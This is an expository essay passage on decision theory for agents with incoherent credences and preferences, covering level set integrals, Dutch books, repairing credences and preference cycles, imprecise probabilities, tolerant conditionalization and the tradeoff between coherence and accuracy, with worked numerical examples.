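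Even an irrelevant detail can reverse a choice. In an example from Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, Cináed has to buy one of two bets for £4. One pays £10 if it rains and the other pays £10 if it doesn't. His credences are:

| | Windy | Calm | Windy or calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| No rain | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

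Neither bet depends on the wind, but which bet is worth more depends on whether he considers it. If he ignores the wind, the bet on rain is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2 and the bet on no rain is worth 0. If he considers all four kinds of weather separately, his credences in the two rainy kinds total only 0.4, so the bet on rain is worth 0 and the bet on no rain is worth 2.

Hedden holds that incoherent agents should still maximise expected utility, and that when two groupings conflict, the fault lies in the credences, not the rule. Pettigrew suggests instead that Cináed may act on either grouping. Hedden may be right that the credences are at fault, but Cináed still has to buy a bet, and he cannot use either view to decide which one.

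A fixed rule for grouping states would settle the choice. Pruss considers comparing options by the largest groups of states within which every option's payoff stays the same. This rule makes the walker choose as if they had credence 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and it leads to fewer Dutch books than valuing each option separately. But the groups then depend on which options are available. Offered only the bets on rain and no rain, Cináed would ignore the wind and bet on rain. If a third option lost £1 on windy days and nothing on calm ones, he would have to use all four kinds of weather and would switch to the bet on no rain. He would switch even though the third option is worth −0.5 to him, less than either bet.

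### Preferring an option that always pays less

Valuing each option separately avoids that problem but creates a worse one. Suppose an agent is certain that exactly one of a and b will happen, but has credence 0.2 in each. One wager pays 1 if a happens and 0.9 if b happens. If the agent weights each payoff by its credence and adds the results, this wager is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.38. Another wager pays 0.8 either way, which is a single payoff with credence 1, so it is worth 0.8. The agent therefore prefers the second wager, though it pays less whatever happens.

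A reader gave a similar example in reply to *Lebesgue sums previsions don't always lead to Dutch Books for inconsistent credences* (Pruss 2020), and Pruss agreed that inconsistent credences always allow one. Pettigrew proves nearly the same thing. If an agent's credences are not a probability function, or a probability function scaled down by a constant, the possibilities can be divided in two ways whose credences have different totals, x and a larger y. Here the division into a and b totals 0.4, and the undivided "a or b" totals 1. Suppose one option pays slightly less than y in every group of the division that totals x, and a second pays slightly more than x in every group of the division that totals y. If the payoffs are close enough to y and x, the first option pays more in every case, but its value is below x × y and the second option's value is above x × y.

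Avoiding Dutch books doesn't protect an agent from this. Hedden described credences that nobody can exploit with a Dutch book if the agent maximises expected utility. Pettigrew shows that an agent with those credences still assigns a value of 59.2 to an option that pays 74 or 75, and a value of 54.6 to one that pays 77 or 78.

### Pruss's level set integral

In *Avoiding Dutch Books despite inconsistent credences* (2021), Pruss developed a calculation that doesn't have this fault. For each level of payoff, the agent takes its credence that the wager will pay more than that level, then adds up these credences over all levels. The wager on a and b is certain to pay more than any level below 0.9, which contributes 0.9 to the total. It pays more than the levels between 0.9 and 1 only if a happens, which contributes 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The wager is worth 0.92, so the agent prefers it to the certain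 0.8.

Pruss calls the result a level set integral. If the possible payoffs, from lowest to highest, are y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the value is

y₁ + (y₂ − y₁) × c(more than y₁) + (y₃ − y₂) × c(more than y₂) + …,

where c is the agent's credence. The agent starts with the worst payoff, which it is sure to get, and adds each further step multiplied by its credence that the payoff will go beyond the step before. For coherent credences the result is the ordinary expected utility. Economists know the same formula as the Choquet integral.

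The payoffs alone determine which credences the agent needs, so the agent does not have to choose a grouping. Cináed values the bet on rain at −4 + 10 × 0.6 = 2 and the bet on no rain at −4 + 10 × 0.4 = 0. The wind does not affect either value. The walker values leaving the umbrella at 6 and taking it at 5.

The method also limits the damage from bad credences, and Pruss (2019) describes it as harm reduction. In *Expected utility and inconsistent credences*, he imagines someone with credence 0.01 in heads, 0.01 in tails and 1 in "heads or tails". A certain $100 is worth $100 to this person whether we use the level set integral or multiply each payoff by its credence and add the results. If the payment is $99 on heads and $101 on tails, it is worth $2 by the multiplication method and 99 + 2 × 0.01 = $99.02 by the level set integral.

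The method requires credence 0 in contradictions, credence 1 in tautologies, and monotonicity, which means that credence in a claim is never higher than credence in anything it implies. Pruss reports in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism* that an agent who meets the first two requirements always values an option above any option that pays less in every case if and only if its credences are monotonic. The "if" part holds because, when one option always pays more than another, the better option pays more than any given level whenever the worse one does. The agent's credence that an option pays more than that level must therefore be at least as high for the better option.

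Without monotonicity, an agent can again prefer a bet that pays less in every case. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 that a man is a Republican lawyer but only 0.2 that he is a lawyer. A bet that pays $1 if he is a Republican lawyer is worth $0.50 to them. A bet that pays $1.01 if he is a lawyer and $0.01 if he isn't is worth only $0.21 to them, even though it pays more in every case. Kahneman and Tversky's experiment suggests that such credences are common, and Pruss accepts that many irrational agents will violate monotonicity.

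Monotonicity is also hard to check, because it covers implications that take a long proof to find. A limited agent could restrict it to the implications it has noticed. The agent would then avoid options that are worse in every personal possibility, and Hacking's test requires no more than this of its credences.

### How the agent avoids a Dutch book

Suppose a bookmaker offers the walker a bet for 0.55 that returns 1 if it rains. The net payoff is 0.45 if it rains and −0.55 if it doesn't, so the level set integral is −0.55 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.05, and the walker buys the bet. The bookmaker then offers a bet on no rain on the same terms. This bet is also worth 0.05 by itself, but the two bets together lose 0.10 whether or not it rains, so together they are worth −0.10. The walker refuses the second bet because holding only the first is worth more.

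In *Previsions for inconsistent credences and arguments for probabilism* (2019), Pruss generalizes this into a rule that an agent accepts a new bet only if it raises the value of all the agent's bets taken together. The agent starts with no bets, a position worth 0, and each bet it accepts raises that value. A set of bets that loses in every case has a negative value, so the agent can never hold one.

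This rule differs from Thornley's rule for agents with incomplete preferences, under which the agent remembers options it can no longer have. The walker's first bet is still unsettled, so it affects what the walker can win or lose, and taking it into account doesn't mean honouring a sunk cost. But the walker has to remember that bet. A walker who forgets the bet on rain will also buy the bet on no rain and lose 0.10. The order of the offers matters too. If the bet on no rain had come first, the walker would have bought it and refused the other, with the same opinion about the weather.

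Some of the prices are odd too. An agent with credence 0.99 in a claim and 0.99 in its negation will pay up to £99 for a £100 bet on the claim. Pettigrew thinks £50 is a more sensible limit, because the agent is equally confident of winning and losing. We get that limit if we weight the net gain or loss in each outcome by the agent's credence in that outcome. But this calculation goes wrong for Dima, who has credence 0.01 in rain and 0 in no rain. Dima would pay £99 for a £100 bet on rain, because the calculation gives no weight to losing. With the level set integral, Dima pays at most £1.

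### What the method gives up

An agent that uses level sets will violate independence. The level set integral of a $100 bet is 100 times the agent's credence in winning it. An agent with credence 1/3 in red, 0 in black, 1/3 in "red or yellow" and 2/3 in "black or yellow" therefore makes the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn problem, preferring a bet on red to one on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". Anyone who thinks Ellsberg's subjects were reasonable will not see this as a flaw.

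Pruss (2020), in *A problem for Level Set Integrals*, found a more serious cost. Someone has credence 1/4 in heads, 1/4 in tails and 1 in "heads or tails". They first choose between a certain $1 and $3 on heads. The $3 on heads is worth only $0.75, so they take the $1. Then they choose between another certain $1 and $3 on tails:

| First choice, then second | Heads | Tails | Level set integral |
|---|---|---|---|
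| $1, then $1 | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| $1, then $3 on tails | $1 | $4 | $1.75 |
| $3 on heads, then $1 | $4 | $1 | $1.75 |
| $3 on heads, then $3 on tails | $3 | $3 | $3 |

After taking the first $1, they prefer to take the second, and they end up with $2 when they could have had $3 for certain. Taking earlier choices into account doesn't help here, because the mistake comes from not knowing about the later choice.

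If they know both choices in advance, they can compare all four plans and pick the last. They will still prefer that plan at the second choice, because once they have chosen $3 on heads, adding $3 on tails gives a total worth $3, while adding $1 gives a total worth $1.75. Pruss compares this to a chess player who gives up a knight to take a rook on the next move. In the money pump for independence, by contrast, the agent had to refuse an offer it wanted at the time. But real offers often arrive unannounced, and a coherent agent can take them one at a time without choosing a dominated sequence, as long as its choices don't affect what comes next. Pruss sketches a proof that level sets cause this trouble for any credences that don't add up.

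Ramsey's formula gave these same credences to the cautious Ann, who has credences of 0.5 but squares them. She would value every wager on the coin exactly as this person does. Cautious agents of the kind Buchak describes can therefore choose the same dominated sequence, so anyone who thinks their caution is rational can't treat choosing it as proof of irrationality.

A reader of Pruss's posts doubted that the method is practical. A coin and a die have 12 joint outcomes, which combine into 2¹², or 4,096, different claims. An incoherent agent can't work out its credence in one claim from its credences in the others, so it has to store each one separately. That is a fair worry about storage, but valuing a single wager takes very few credences. A wager with three possible payoffs needs only two, and the number grows as the agent adds bets to what it already holds.

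### Repairing the credences first

The same reader also asked why someone who knows that their credences are inconsistent would calculate with them instead of reconciling them first. Pruss agreed that such a person should reconcile them, but asked what someone who doesn't know of the inconsistency should do. The level set integral gives the ordinary answer when credences are coherent, so an agent can use it without first checking whether theirs are.

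An agent that does repair its credences can move to the nearest coherent ones, using one of the distance measures already described, and then maximise expected utility. The agent with credence 0.2 in a and 0.2 in b moves to 0.5 and 0.5 and values the first wager at 0.95. If it keeps the new credences, groupings, Dutch books and unannounced offers are no longer a problem for it.

But the result of a repair can also depend on which credences are grouped together. If Cináed looks only at his credences in rain and no rain, they are 0.6 and 0.4, which already add up to 1, so he bets on rain. If he looks only at his credences in the four kinds of weather, they also add up to 1, but they imply a credence of 0.4 in rain, so he bets against it. If he includes all six credences and minimises the sum of the squared changes, his new credence in rain is 8/15, or about 0.53, and he bets on rain. An agent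 that repairs only the credences it is using will therefore keep some of its inconsistency.

The nearest coherent credences may also be the wrong ones. Konek's example is Joshua, who has credence 0.2 in both heads and tails although he knows that the chance of heads is 0.2. After moving to 0.5 in each, he takes the worse of his two options. The level set integral also ranks the options wrongly, giving the worse one a value of 3.2 and the better one 0.4. Joshua's credences in heads and tails are equal, so no calculation that uses only them can show that tails is likelier. He has to go back to what he knows about the coin. Konek accepts that, for someone with no such knowledge, moving straight to the nearest coherent credences is as good a repair as any.

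Repairing incoherent credences also takes effort. Finding the nearest coherent credences is at least as hard as checking whether the present ones are coherent, and no known method can do that check quickly in every case. Staffel allows that an agent may have better uses for its mental energy. Such an agent still has to act, and can reasonably use level sets in the meantime.

### Keeping a set of probabilities

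An agent can also treat its conflicting credences as limits instead of settling on a number between them. The walker's credences suggest a probability of rain between 0.4 and 0.6. For the agent with credence 0.2 in a and 0.2 in b, the probability of a ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent then has a set of coherent probability functions and needs a rule for choosing an action based on the whole set.

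When only two outcomes are possible and their credences total less than 1, the level set integral is the lowest expected utility under any function in this set. For example, the first wager on a and b has expected utilities from 0.92 to 0.98, and its integral is 0.92. If the credences total more than 1, the integral is the highest expected utility. The agent with credences of 0.2 and 0.2 therefore acts like a pessimist, while the walker acts like an optimist and so overpays for bets.

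Many philosophers think that even an ideal agent should sometimes have such a set. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Adam Elga (2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems wrong to assign any exact probability to the next object being toothpaste. Elga still argues that a perfectly rational agent must have an exact probability, because no rule for choosing with a set is acceptable.

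The argument uses two bets, which the agent knows it will get one after the other:

| | H is true | H is false | Expected value if H has probability 0.1 | If H has probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |

Accepting both bets guarantees $5, so Elga thinks it irrational to refuse both. A permissive rule allows any option that is best according to at least one probability function in the agent's set, so an agent whose probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8 may refuse either bet. Isaac Levi defended a rule of this kind and accepted that it lets the agent refuse both. Peter Walley favoured a still more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some single alternative beats it on every function. Seamus Bradley compares the two rules and concludes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are difficult on any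 rule.

A stricter rule would use the midpoint, here 0.45. Elga objects that an agent whose evidence is too vague for an exact probability should not have to value a $100 bet at exactly $45. This objection has less force for someone whose set comes from incoherence, because they never claimed that exact numbers were inappropriate. With only two outcomes, the midpoint is the nearest coherent credence, so this rule amounts to repair.

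Elga also rejects rules that make the second choice depend on the first. An agent might narrow its set to fit what it has just done, but then putting on a raincoat would make it more confident of rain. It might instead plan to accept bet B after refusing bet A. But someone who cares only about money faces the same possible gains and losses from bet B whether or not anyone offered bet A. This objection again assumes separability, and people who reject that assumption in the debate over incomplete preferences can reject it here.

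Sarah Moss proposes that an agent with a set of probability functions has to identify with one of them when it acts. On one reading, the agent accepts a probability as a basis for its decision without coming to believe it. A person can then put on the raincoat and stay undecided about the rain. This avoids the raincoat objection, but an agent still passes up $5 if it refuses bet A while identifying with 0.7 and then refuses bet B while identifying with 0.3. Moss's proposal prevents this only if the agent identifies with the same function for as long as its bets are connected.

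Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that agents with sets of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Elga had already conceded part of this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), where he accepts that his argument fails against an agent that looks ahead and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. This agent takes both bets. It foresees that if it takes bet A, it will then want bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, and that if it refuses bet A, it will refuse bet B as well and gain nothing.

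This cautious rule has a different drawback. It can make an agent pay to avoid information. Suppose the agent can choose between a bet that pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads and a certain £0.40. It takes the bet, which is worth £0.50. Before it chooses, someone offers to tell it whether the coin "matches" the stranger's bag, where heads matches toothpaste and tails matches anything else. If the agent's probability for toothpaste runs from 0.1 to 0.8, its probability for heads will run from 0.1 to 0.8 after hearing of a match and from 0.2 to 0.9 after a mismatch. In both cases the bet's lowest expected value falls below £0.40, so the agent takes the certain money. It would therefore pay up to £0.10 not to be told. Good's theorem, that free information never has a negative expected value, holds only for agents with a single probability function.

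Elga aims his argument at perfectly rational agents and says it is not an objection to these rules as advice for non-ideal agents. Whether a limited agent should use the rules depends on how often it will meet offers like those Elga describes and whether it would do better with any of the alternatives.

### Choosing a procedure

The procedures can recommend different options even in a very simple case. Here the agent again has credence 0.2 in a, 0.2 in b and 1 in "a or b":

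| | 1 on a, 0.9 on b | 0.8 either way | 2 on a, nothing on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs weighted one by one | 0.38 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Level set integral | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Nearest coherent credences | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Set of probabilities | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

Only the first method selects the option that always pays less than another, so no agent has a good reason to use it. Repair selects the gamble that pays 2 or nothing, the level set integral selects the gamble that pays about the same either way, and a permissive rule for sets allows either gamble.

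Richard Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, thinks standard decision theory is right for people who have reached a view on everything relevant to a decision and thought through what follows. Others can either make up their minds or use a different rule. Making up one's mind here means repairing the inconsistent credences. Repair suits an agent that has found its inconsistency and either has evidence showing which credence to change or will use the same credences many times. Of these procedures, only repair protects an agent against a long series of offers it can't foresee.

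Level sets suit an agent that faces a single choice, or a series of choices it knows in advance, and that either has no time to look for inconsistencies or doesn't suspect any. The agent's credences must be monotonic, and it must remember the bets it holds. It should be more cautious about using level sets if its credences in mutually exclusive claims total more than 1, because the method then makes it optimistic.

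A set of probabilities suits an agent whose credences conflict because its evidence conflicts, such as someone with two forecasts and no reason to trust one more than the other. In an interview with the LSE (2016), Bradley advises policymakers to act more cautiously when much is at stake and information is sparse. Someone deciding whether to build a flood barrier could therefore choose the option with the highest minimum expected utility, but use the midpoint of the same forecasts to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

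## Revising incoherent beliefs and preferences

An agent that finds a conflict among its attitudes has to change at least one of them. The conflict alone doesn't determine which one, but the agent can use the relative strengths of its attitudes to decide. Suppose an agent prefers A to B by 3, B to C by 2, and C to A by 1, where each number is the most it would pay to swap the worse option for the better one.

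### Two repairs for a circle of preferences

The simplest repair is to drop the weakest preference. Without the preference for C over A, the order is A, B, C.

niplav, who writes under that name on the forum LessWrong, works out a general version of this repair for preferences without strengths. The method removes the smallest set of comparisons that breaks every circle, then fills in any comparisons that are missing. niplav proves that this yields exactly the complete rankings that differ from the original preferences in the fewest places. A circle of three has three equally good repairs, because removing any one comparison breaks it, and the strengths can settle the tie. With many options, finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so an agent with a long list of tangled preferences may have to accept a rough answer.

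niplav also considers Hodge decomposition, which adjusts the strengths instead of deleting comparisons. If the agent had a score for each option, every strength would be a difference between two scores, and the strengths would add up to zero around any circle. Here they add up to 6, which is what a trader could collect by taking the agent round the circle once. The method takes an equal share of this surplus from each step:

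| Preference | Original strength | Cyclic part | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C over A | 1 | 2 | −1 |

A negative strength reverses the preference, so A is now ahead of C by 1. A is also ahead of B by 1, and B is level with C.

The two repairs give different results for B and C because the decomposition still uses the preference for C over A as evidence. Comparing the two directly, the agent puts B ahead of C by 2. But the agent also puts A ahead of B by 3 and C ahead of A by 1, which together imply that C is ahead of B by 4. The decomposition gives the direct comparison twice the weight of the indirect one, because the indirect one has two steps and so two chances of error. B's lead over C is therefore two thirds of 2 minus one third of 4, which is zero.

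The repairs also assume different kinds of mistake. If the agent keeps the two stronger preferences, A must be ahead of C by 3 + 2 = 5, so the agent was wrong by 6 about that pair and right about the others. The decomposition implies that it was wrong by 2 about every pair. The corrections add up to 6 either way, but their squares add up to 36 for the first repair and 12 for the second, and 12 is the lowest possible sum of squares. An agent that was half asleep when it compared C with A should drop that preference, while an agent whose comparisons are all slightly unreliable should spread the correction. The strengths alone can't show which is the case, just as Joshua's credences couldn't show that his coin favoured tails.

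Repairs of this kind are less useful for gaps in preferences. niplav's method always produces a complete ranking, so it returns both possible orders as equally good when someone can't compare the Fabergé egg with the wedding album. niplav also tries two ways of representing inconsistent preferences among lotteries and finds neither satisfactory.

### Learning from incoherent credences

Credences usually change because the agent learns something. Conditionalization, the usual rule for this, presupposes coherent credences, and De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, look for a replacement that also works without them. In their example, with a late train and rain filled in for the letters A and B, Jane and Clara both start with these credences:

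| Claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| Rain and a late train | 0.4 |
| Rain and a punctual train | 0.4 |
| Rain | 0.9 |
| No rain | 0.1 |

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 in rain, 0.4 in rain with a late train, and 0.4 in rain with a punctual train. If they learn that it is raining, conditionalization divides their credence in each rainy case by their credence in rain. Dividing by 0.9 gives about 0.44 for each case, and these don't add up to 1. But their credences in the two cases imply a credence of 0.8 in rain, and dividing by that gives 0.5 for each. For a coherent agent, both calculations always give the same result.

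The usual betting argument for conditionalization doesn't settle whether incoherent agents should conditionalize. It uses a Dutch strategy, which is a Dutch book with some of the bets placed after the agent has learned something, like the one against the mathematician who planned to split the difference between two conjectures. A coherent agent can avoid a sure loss by planning to conditionalize, but Jane and Clara face one whatever they plan, because their starting credences already allow it.

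De Bona and Staffel therefore measure how much a plan *adds* to the sure loss when no stake exceeds 1. Jane and Clara's starting credences can cost them 0.10. A bookmaker buys a bet on each rainy case from them for 0.40 and sells them a bet on rain for 0.90. If it rains, Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in a late train, which adds nothing to the loss. Clara plans to have credence 0.3, so the bookmaker can do better against her:

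1. Buy from her, for 0.40, a bet that pays 1 if it rains and the train is punctual.
2. Sell her, for 0.63, a bet that pays 0.70 if it rains.
3. If it rains, buy from her, for 0.30, a bet that pays 1 if the train is late.

On a dry day the bookmaker keeps 0.63 − 0.40 = 0.23. On a rainy day the bookmaker pays out another 0.70 + 0.30 = 1 but collects 1 whether or not the train is late, so the profit is again 0.23. Clara's plan adds 0.13 to her possible loss.

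A plan that adds nothing to the agent's loss satisfies what De Bona and Staffel call tolerant conditionalization. To find such a plan, the agent takes the coherent credences nearest to her own, measured by the sum of the differences, and conditionalizes those. Jane's nearest coherent credences keep 0.9 for rain and divide the missing 0.1 between the two rainy cases in any proportion, so any planned credence from 0.4/0.9 to 0.5/0.9 (about 0.44 to 0.56) satisfies the rule. If her credence in no rain were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the nearest coherent credences would put rain at 0.8 instead of 0.9, and only a planned credence of 0.5 would satisfy the rule. The usual formula would still recommend 0.4/0.9, which would add to her loss.

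For a coherent agent, tolerant conditionalization is the same as ordinary conditionalization. An incoherent agent that follows it becomes coherent. If the agent learns only a tautology, the method moves the agent to the nearest coherent credences.

The earlier objection that the nearest coherent credences may not fit the evidence applies here too. De Bona and Staffel accept this and don't treat tolerant conditionalization as a requirement. They think it suits agents who don't know the source of their incoherence, and that an agent who discovers the particular mistake should correct that mistake instead. They also cite experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which people's credence in one event when they supposed that a second had happened didn't match their credence after they learned that it had. A modeller therefore can't find out how people will update just by asking them to suppose something.

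### A coin toss that reverses a ranking

In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic draws a more pessimistic conclusion from a different way of updating. The agent multiplies its credence in each possibility by how likely the evidence is if that possibility is true. Normally it would then rescale the results to add up to 1, but Babic omits this step because rescaling would erase the incoherence being measured.

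Two agents, Ada and Ben, have opinions about θ, the chance that a coin lands tails. Since θ can be any number from 0 to 1, each agent's credences form a curve, and the area under the curve over any range is the agent's credence that θ lies in that range. A coherent curve has a total area of 1. The chance of heads is 1 − θ, so when the coin lands heads, each agent multiplies the height of their curve at every θ by 1 − θ. When it lands tails, they multiply it by θ.

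| | Starting curve | Area at the start | Area after heads | Area after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1/(1 − θ) | infinite | 1 | infinite |
| Ben | 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) | π, about 3.14 | π/2, about 1.57 | π/2, about 1.57 |

Ada starts out less coherent than Ben because her curve is infinitely far from every coherent curve. If the coin lands heads, her curve becomes a flat line at height 1 and she is perfectly coherent, while Ben is still incoherent. If it lands tails, she is still infinitely far from coherence and Ben remains more coherent. Which of them ends up more coherent therefore depends on the toss, although both respond to it in the same way.

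Babic thinks a judgement about who is more rational shouldn't depend on luck like this, and concludes that being closer to coherence doesn't in general make credences more rational. Babic is objecting to the argument from accuracy, but is convinced by the argument that less incoherent agents face smaller sure losses.

Much of this depends on leaving out the rescaling. Someone who starts with Ada's flat line is coherent. After heads, their unscaled curve is 1 − θ, which has an area of one half, and the area after tails is the same. Updating without rescaling therefore makes a perfectly coherent person incoherent after any toss. Babic answers that people who care only about full coherence can rescale without difficulty, but that anyone who cares about *degrees* of incoherence would erase what they want to measure. But it isn't clear why they should mind. Under tolerant conditionalization, learning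 is also an opportunity to become coherent, and two agents who both take it can't swap places in the ranking.

Ada is a harder case. Rescaling can help her only if the coin lands heads, because no finite number can rescale an infinite area to 1. De Bona and Staffel's method covers only agents with finitely many credences, so it doesn't apply to her. Statisticians often start with curves of infinite area, like hers, when they want to assume very little about an unknown quantity.

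### Reasoning that only adds attitudes

All these revisions replace some attitudes with others, and it isn't obvious that a person can do this by reasoning. The philosopher John Broome understands rationality as a kind of order among the attitudes a person has at one time. He understands reasoning as a conscious process in which some of these attitudes cause the person to form a new one by following a rule. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019) make this theory precise in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* and ask how far such reasoning can make someone rational.

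In their model, a person is a set of attitudes. A rule consists of some premises and a conclusion, and if the person has all the premises, the rule adds the conclusion. The person keeps applying rules until nothing new appears. What reasoning can achieve depends on the kind of requirement:

| Requirement | Example | Can reasoning meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Closure: if you have certain attitudes, you also have a further one | If you prefer x to y and y to z, you prefer x to z | Yes |
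| Consistency: you don't have all of certain attitudes together | You don't prefer both x to y and y to x | No |
| Completeness: you have at least one of certain attitudes | You prefer x to y, prefer y to x, or are indifferent | Only by putting consistency at risk |

A person needs at most one rule for each closure requirement to meet them all. These rules can never make consistent attitudes inconsistent. If someone's attitudes are consistent, some fully rational set contains them all. That set already satisfies every closure requirement, so the rules never add anything outside it.

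The proof about consistency uses the fact that rules only add attitudes, so a person who starts with a forbidden combination still has it at the end.

Completeness fails because rules that guaranteed it would give some people conflicting attitudes. For example, a rule could make everyone prefer x to y, whatever else they thought. Someone who already preferred y to z and z to x would then have circular preferences. Any set of rules that guaranteed completeness would have the same fault, because it would have to produce one of the required attitudes even in a person who started with none, and so would also produce it in people whose other attitudes conflicted with it. The only exceptions are attitudes that can't conflict with anything.

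Reasoning of this kind makes things worse for the agent with the circle of three preferences. Because the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it comes to prefer A to C, which contradicts its preference for C over A. The same rule also leads it to prefer B to A and C to B, so it ends up preferring every option to every other.

Incoherent credences cause similar trouble. In *Abstract rationality*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2022) allow the model's attitudes to include degrees of belief. The walker with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain could infer from the first that their credence in no rain should be 0.4. But if a rule adds a credence of 0.4 in no rain, the walker still has the credence of 0.6. Conditionalization isn't reasoning in Broome's sense either, because the new credence replaces an old one.

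People do get rid of contradictory beliefs, and Broome attributes this to automatic processes. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that reasoning can trigger these processes. For example, someone may conclude that they ought not to hold a belief, and the belief may then fade. Or a belief they have consciously worked out may displace an old one they had never examined.

Drucker objected in 2021 that Broome's concept of reasoning is too narrow. Someone who concludes by reasoning that it isn't raining normally stops believing that it is, and Drucker counts losing the old belief as part of the reasoning. Dietrich and colleagues reply that only the conclusion is under the person's explicit control. That may be a real difference, but it also means that their result about consistency follows almost directly from a definition, and they call it mathematically trivial. The result is still useful to modellers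 because it shows that describing an agent only by the inferences it makes leaves out how the agent gives anything up, which it must do to repair a conflict.

The result about completeness also depends on how narrowly we define reasoning. Buridan's ass stands between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to go to one instead of the other. Broome thinks it could choose which of two rules to apply, one leading to an intention to go left and the other to an intention to go right. In the 2019 model, nothing stops it from applying both and forming conflicting intentions. Dietrich and colleagues accept in the later paper that reasoning can reach completeness if it can include a choice between conclusions.

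Unlike Buridan's ass, which needs to move, someone who can't rank the egg and the album may have no need to act, and may have no premises from which to infer a preference. Dietrich and colleagues doubt that such a person is irrational. If they are right, people whose choices between the same two options change with the setting may have no preference and be letting automatic processes decide, rather than making the reasoning errors that behavioural economists often attribute to them.

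### Judging an unfinished revision

Revision takes time, and partway through it a person's attitudes can be a mixture of old and new. In *Unfinished Business*, Staffel (2025) argues that people's attitudes towards possible answers while still reasoning belong to a type that philosophers had not recognised, which Staffel calls *transitional* as opposed to *terminal*. Staffel is especially interested in complex reasoning that doesn't move steadily towards an answer. Staffel also distinguishes *pro tem* rationality ("for the time being") from *pro toto* rationality ("for the whole"), and applies these ideas to learning in logic, among other subjects.

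The student working through the truth table for Peirce's law seems to be a natural example of someone who hasn't finished revising. Her credence of 0.82 after two rows is a stage on the way to 1, and it would be odd to criticise it as if it were her final opinion. The same goes for someone in the middle of a repair. If the walker has lowered their credence in rain from 0.6 to 0.5 but hasn't yet reconsidered their credence of 0.6 in no rain, someone who tests them at that moment will find credences that total 1.1. The tester needs to know whether the walker has finished revising before criticising them.

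A standard for unfinished reasoning has to include some requirement of its own, such as not treating a provisional figure as settled. Otherwise, people could excuse any conflict by never finishing the repair. Meeting this standard wouldn't protect the walker from a Dutch book if they had to bet before finishing.

### Whether coherence is worth the cost

A finished repair may not be worth what it costs. David Thorstad, in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, argues that agents with limited time and memory often have to choose between ways of thinking that make their judgements more coherent and ways that make them more accurate. One of the examples is a buyer comparing three cars:

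| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

The buyer takes the cheaper car unless the prices differ by less than $1,000, in which case she takes the safer one. She therefore chooses A over B and B over C, but C over A. Her choices would be consistent if she took the cheaper car and looked at safety only when two prices were equal, but she would then ignore large differences in safety to save a few hundred dollars. Thorstad concludes that the incoherent rule usually leads to better decisions.

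That depends on how much she cares about safety. If each star is worth $600 to her, subtracting the value of each car's stars from its price gives $16,600 for A, $17,100 for B and $17,200 for C. The incoherent rule then picks the better car in two of the three pairs, and the coherent rule picks it in none. But if a star is worth only $100 to her, the coherent rule picks the better car in all three pairs, and the incoherent rule in only one.

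She could also do these sums for every pair, which would be coherent and more accurate than either rule. This takes little effort with two features. Thorstad answers that real choices involve far more information, and a limited agent often can't consider all of it each time. The tradeoff is therefore between coherence, accuracy and effort, and an agent who can spare the effort doesn't face it.

A similar problem arises for judgements of fact. Suppose someone judges which of two cities is larger by going through five clues, such as whether each city has an airport, starting with the most reliable. They stop as soon as one city is ahead by two clues. In Thorstad's example the clues have these values, and a higher value suggests a larger city:

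| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The person judges A larger than B after five clues and B larger than C after four. But C leads A by two after the second clue, so they stop there and judge C larger than A. If they had continued, A would have won by three clues to two. Someone who stopped at the first clue that favoured either city would rank them consistently, with C first, then B, then A, but a single unusual clue could decide the answer. Thorstad expects waiting for a lead of two to be more accurate, because the larger the required lead, the closer the method comes to counting every clue, which often predicts about as well as statistical regression. This is plausible, but Thorstad doesn't test it.

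Using several methods can also produce conflicts. A shopper compares two cereals carefully, picks the muesli and then keeps buying it out of habit while its boxes shrink and its price rises. Eventually the shopper compares them again and switches to granola, although neither cereal has changed since the previous week. A shopper who made a quick comparison every week, based on quality alone, would never switch and would end up with the worse cereal. Thorstad takes the habitual shopper's last two choices to reveal opposite preferences, but someone who buys out of habit may not have compared the cereals that week. This example is weaker than the car example, where the conflict comes from comparisons the buyer makes.

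Thorstad also draws evidence from published research on animals. Psychologists have documented many kinds of incoherent choice in humans but fewer in other animals, and those mostly in relatively sophisticated species. Chimpanzees and bonobos, for instance, respond to how an experimenter frames a choice. Thorstad knows of no credible case in plants. This pattern fits the idea that more complex thinking brings both better decisions and more ways to be inconsistent. The evidence is indirect, however, because researchers have few chances to find a conflict in a creature that makes few kinds of judgement.

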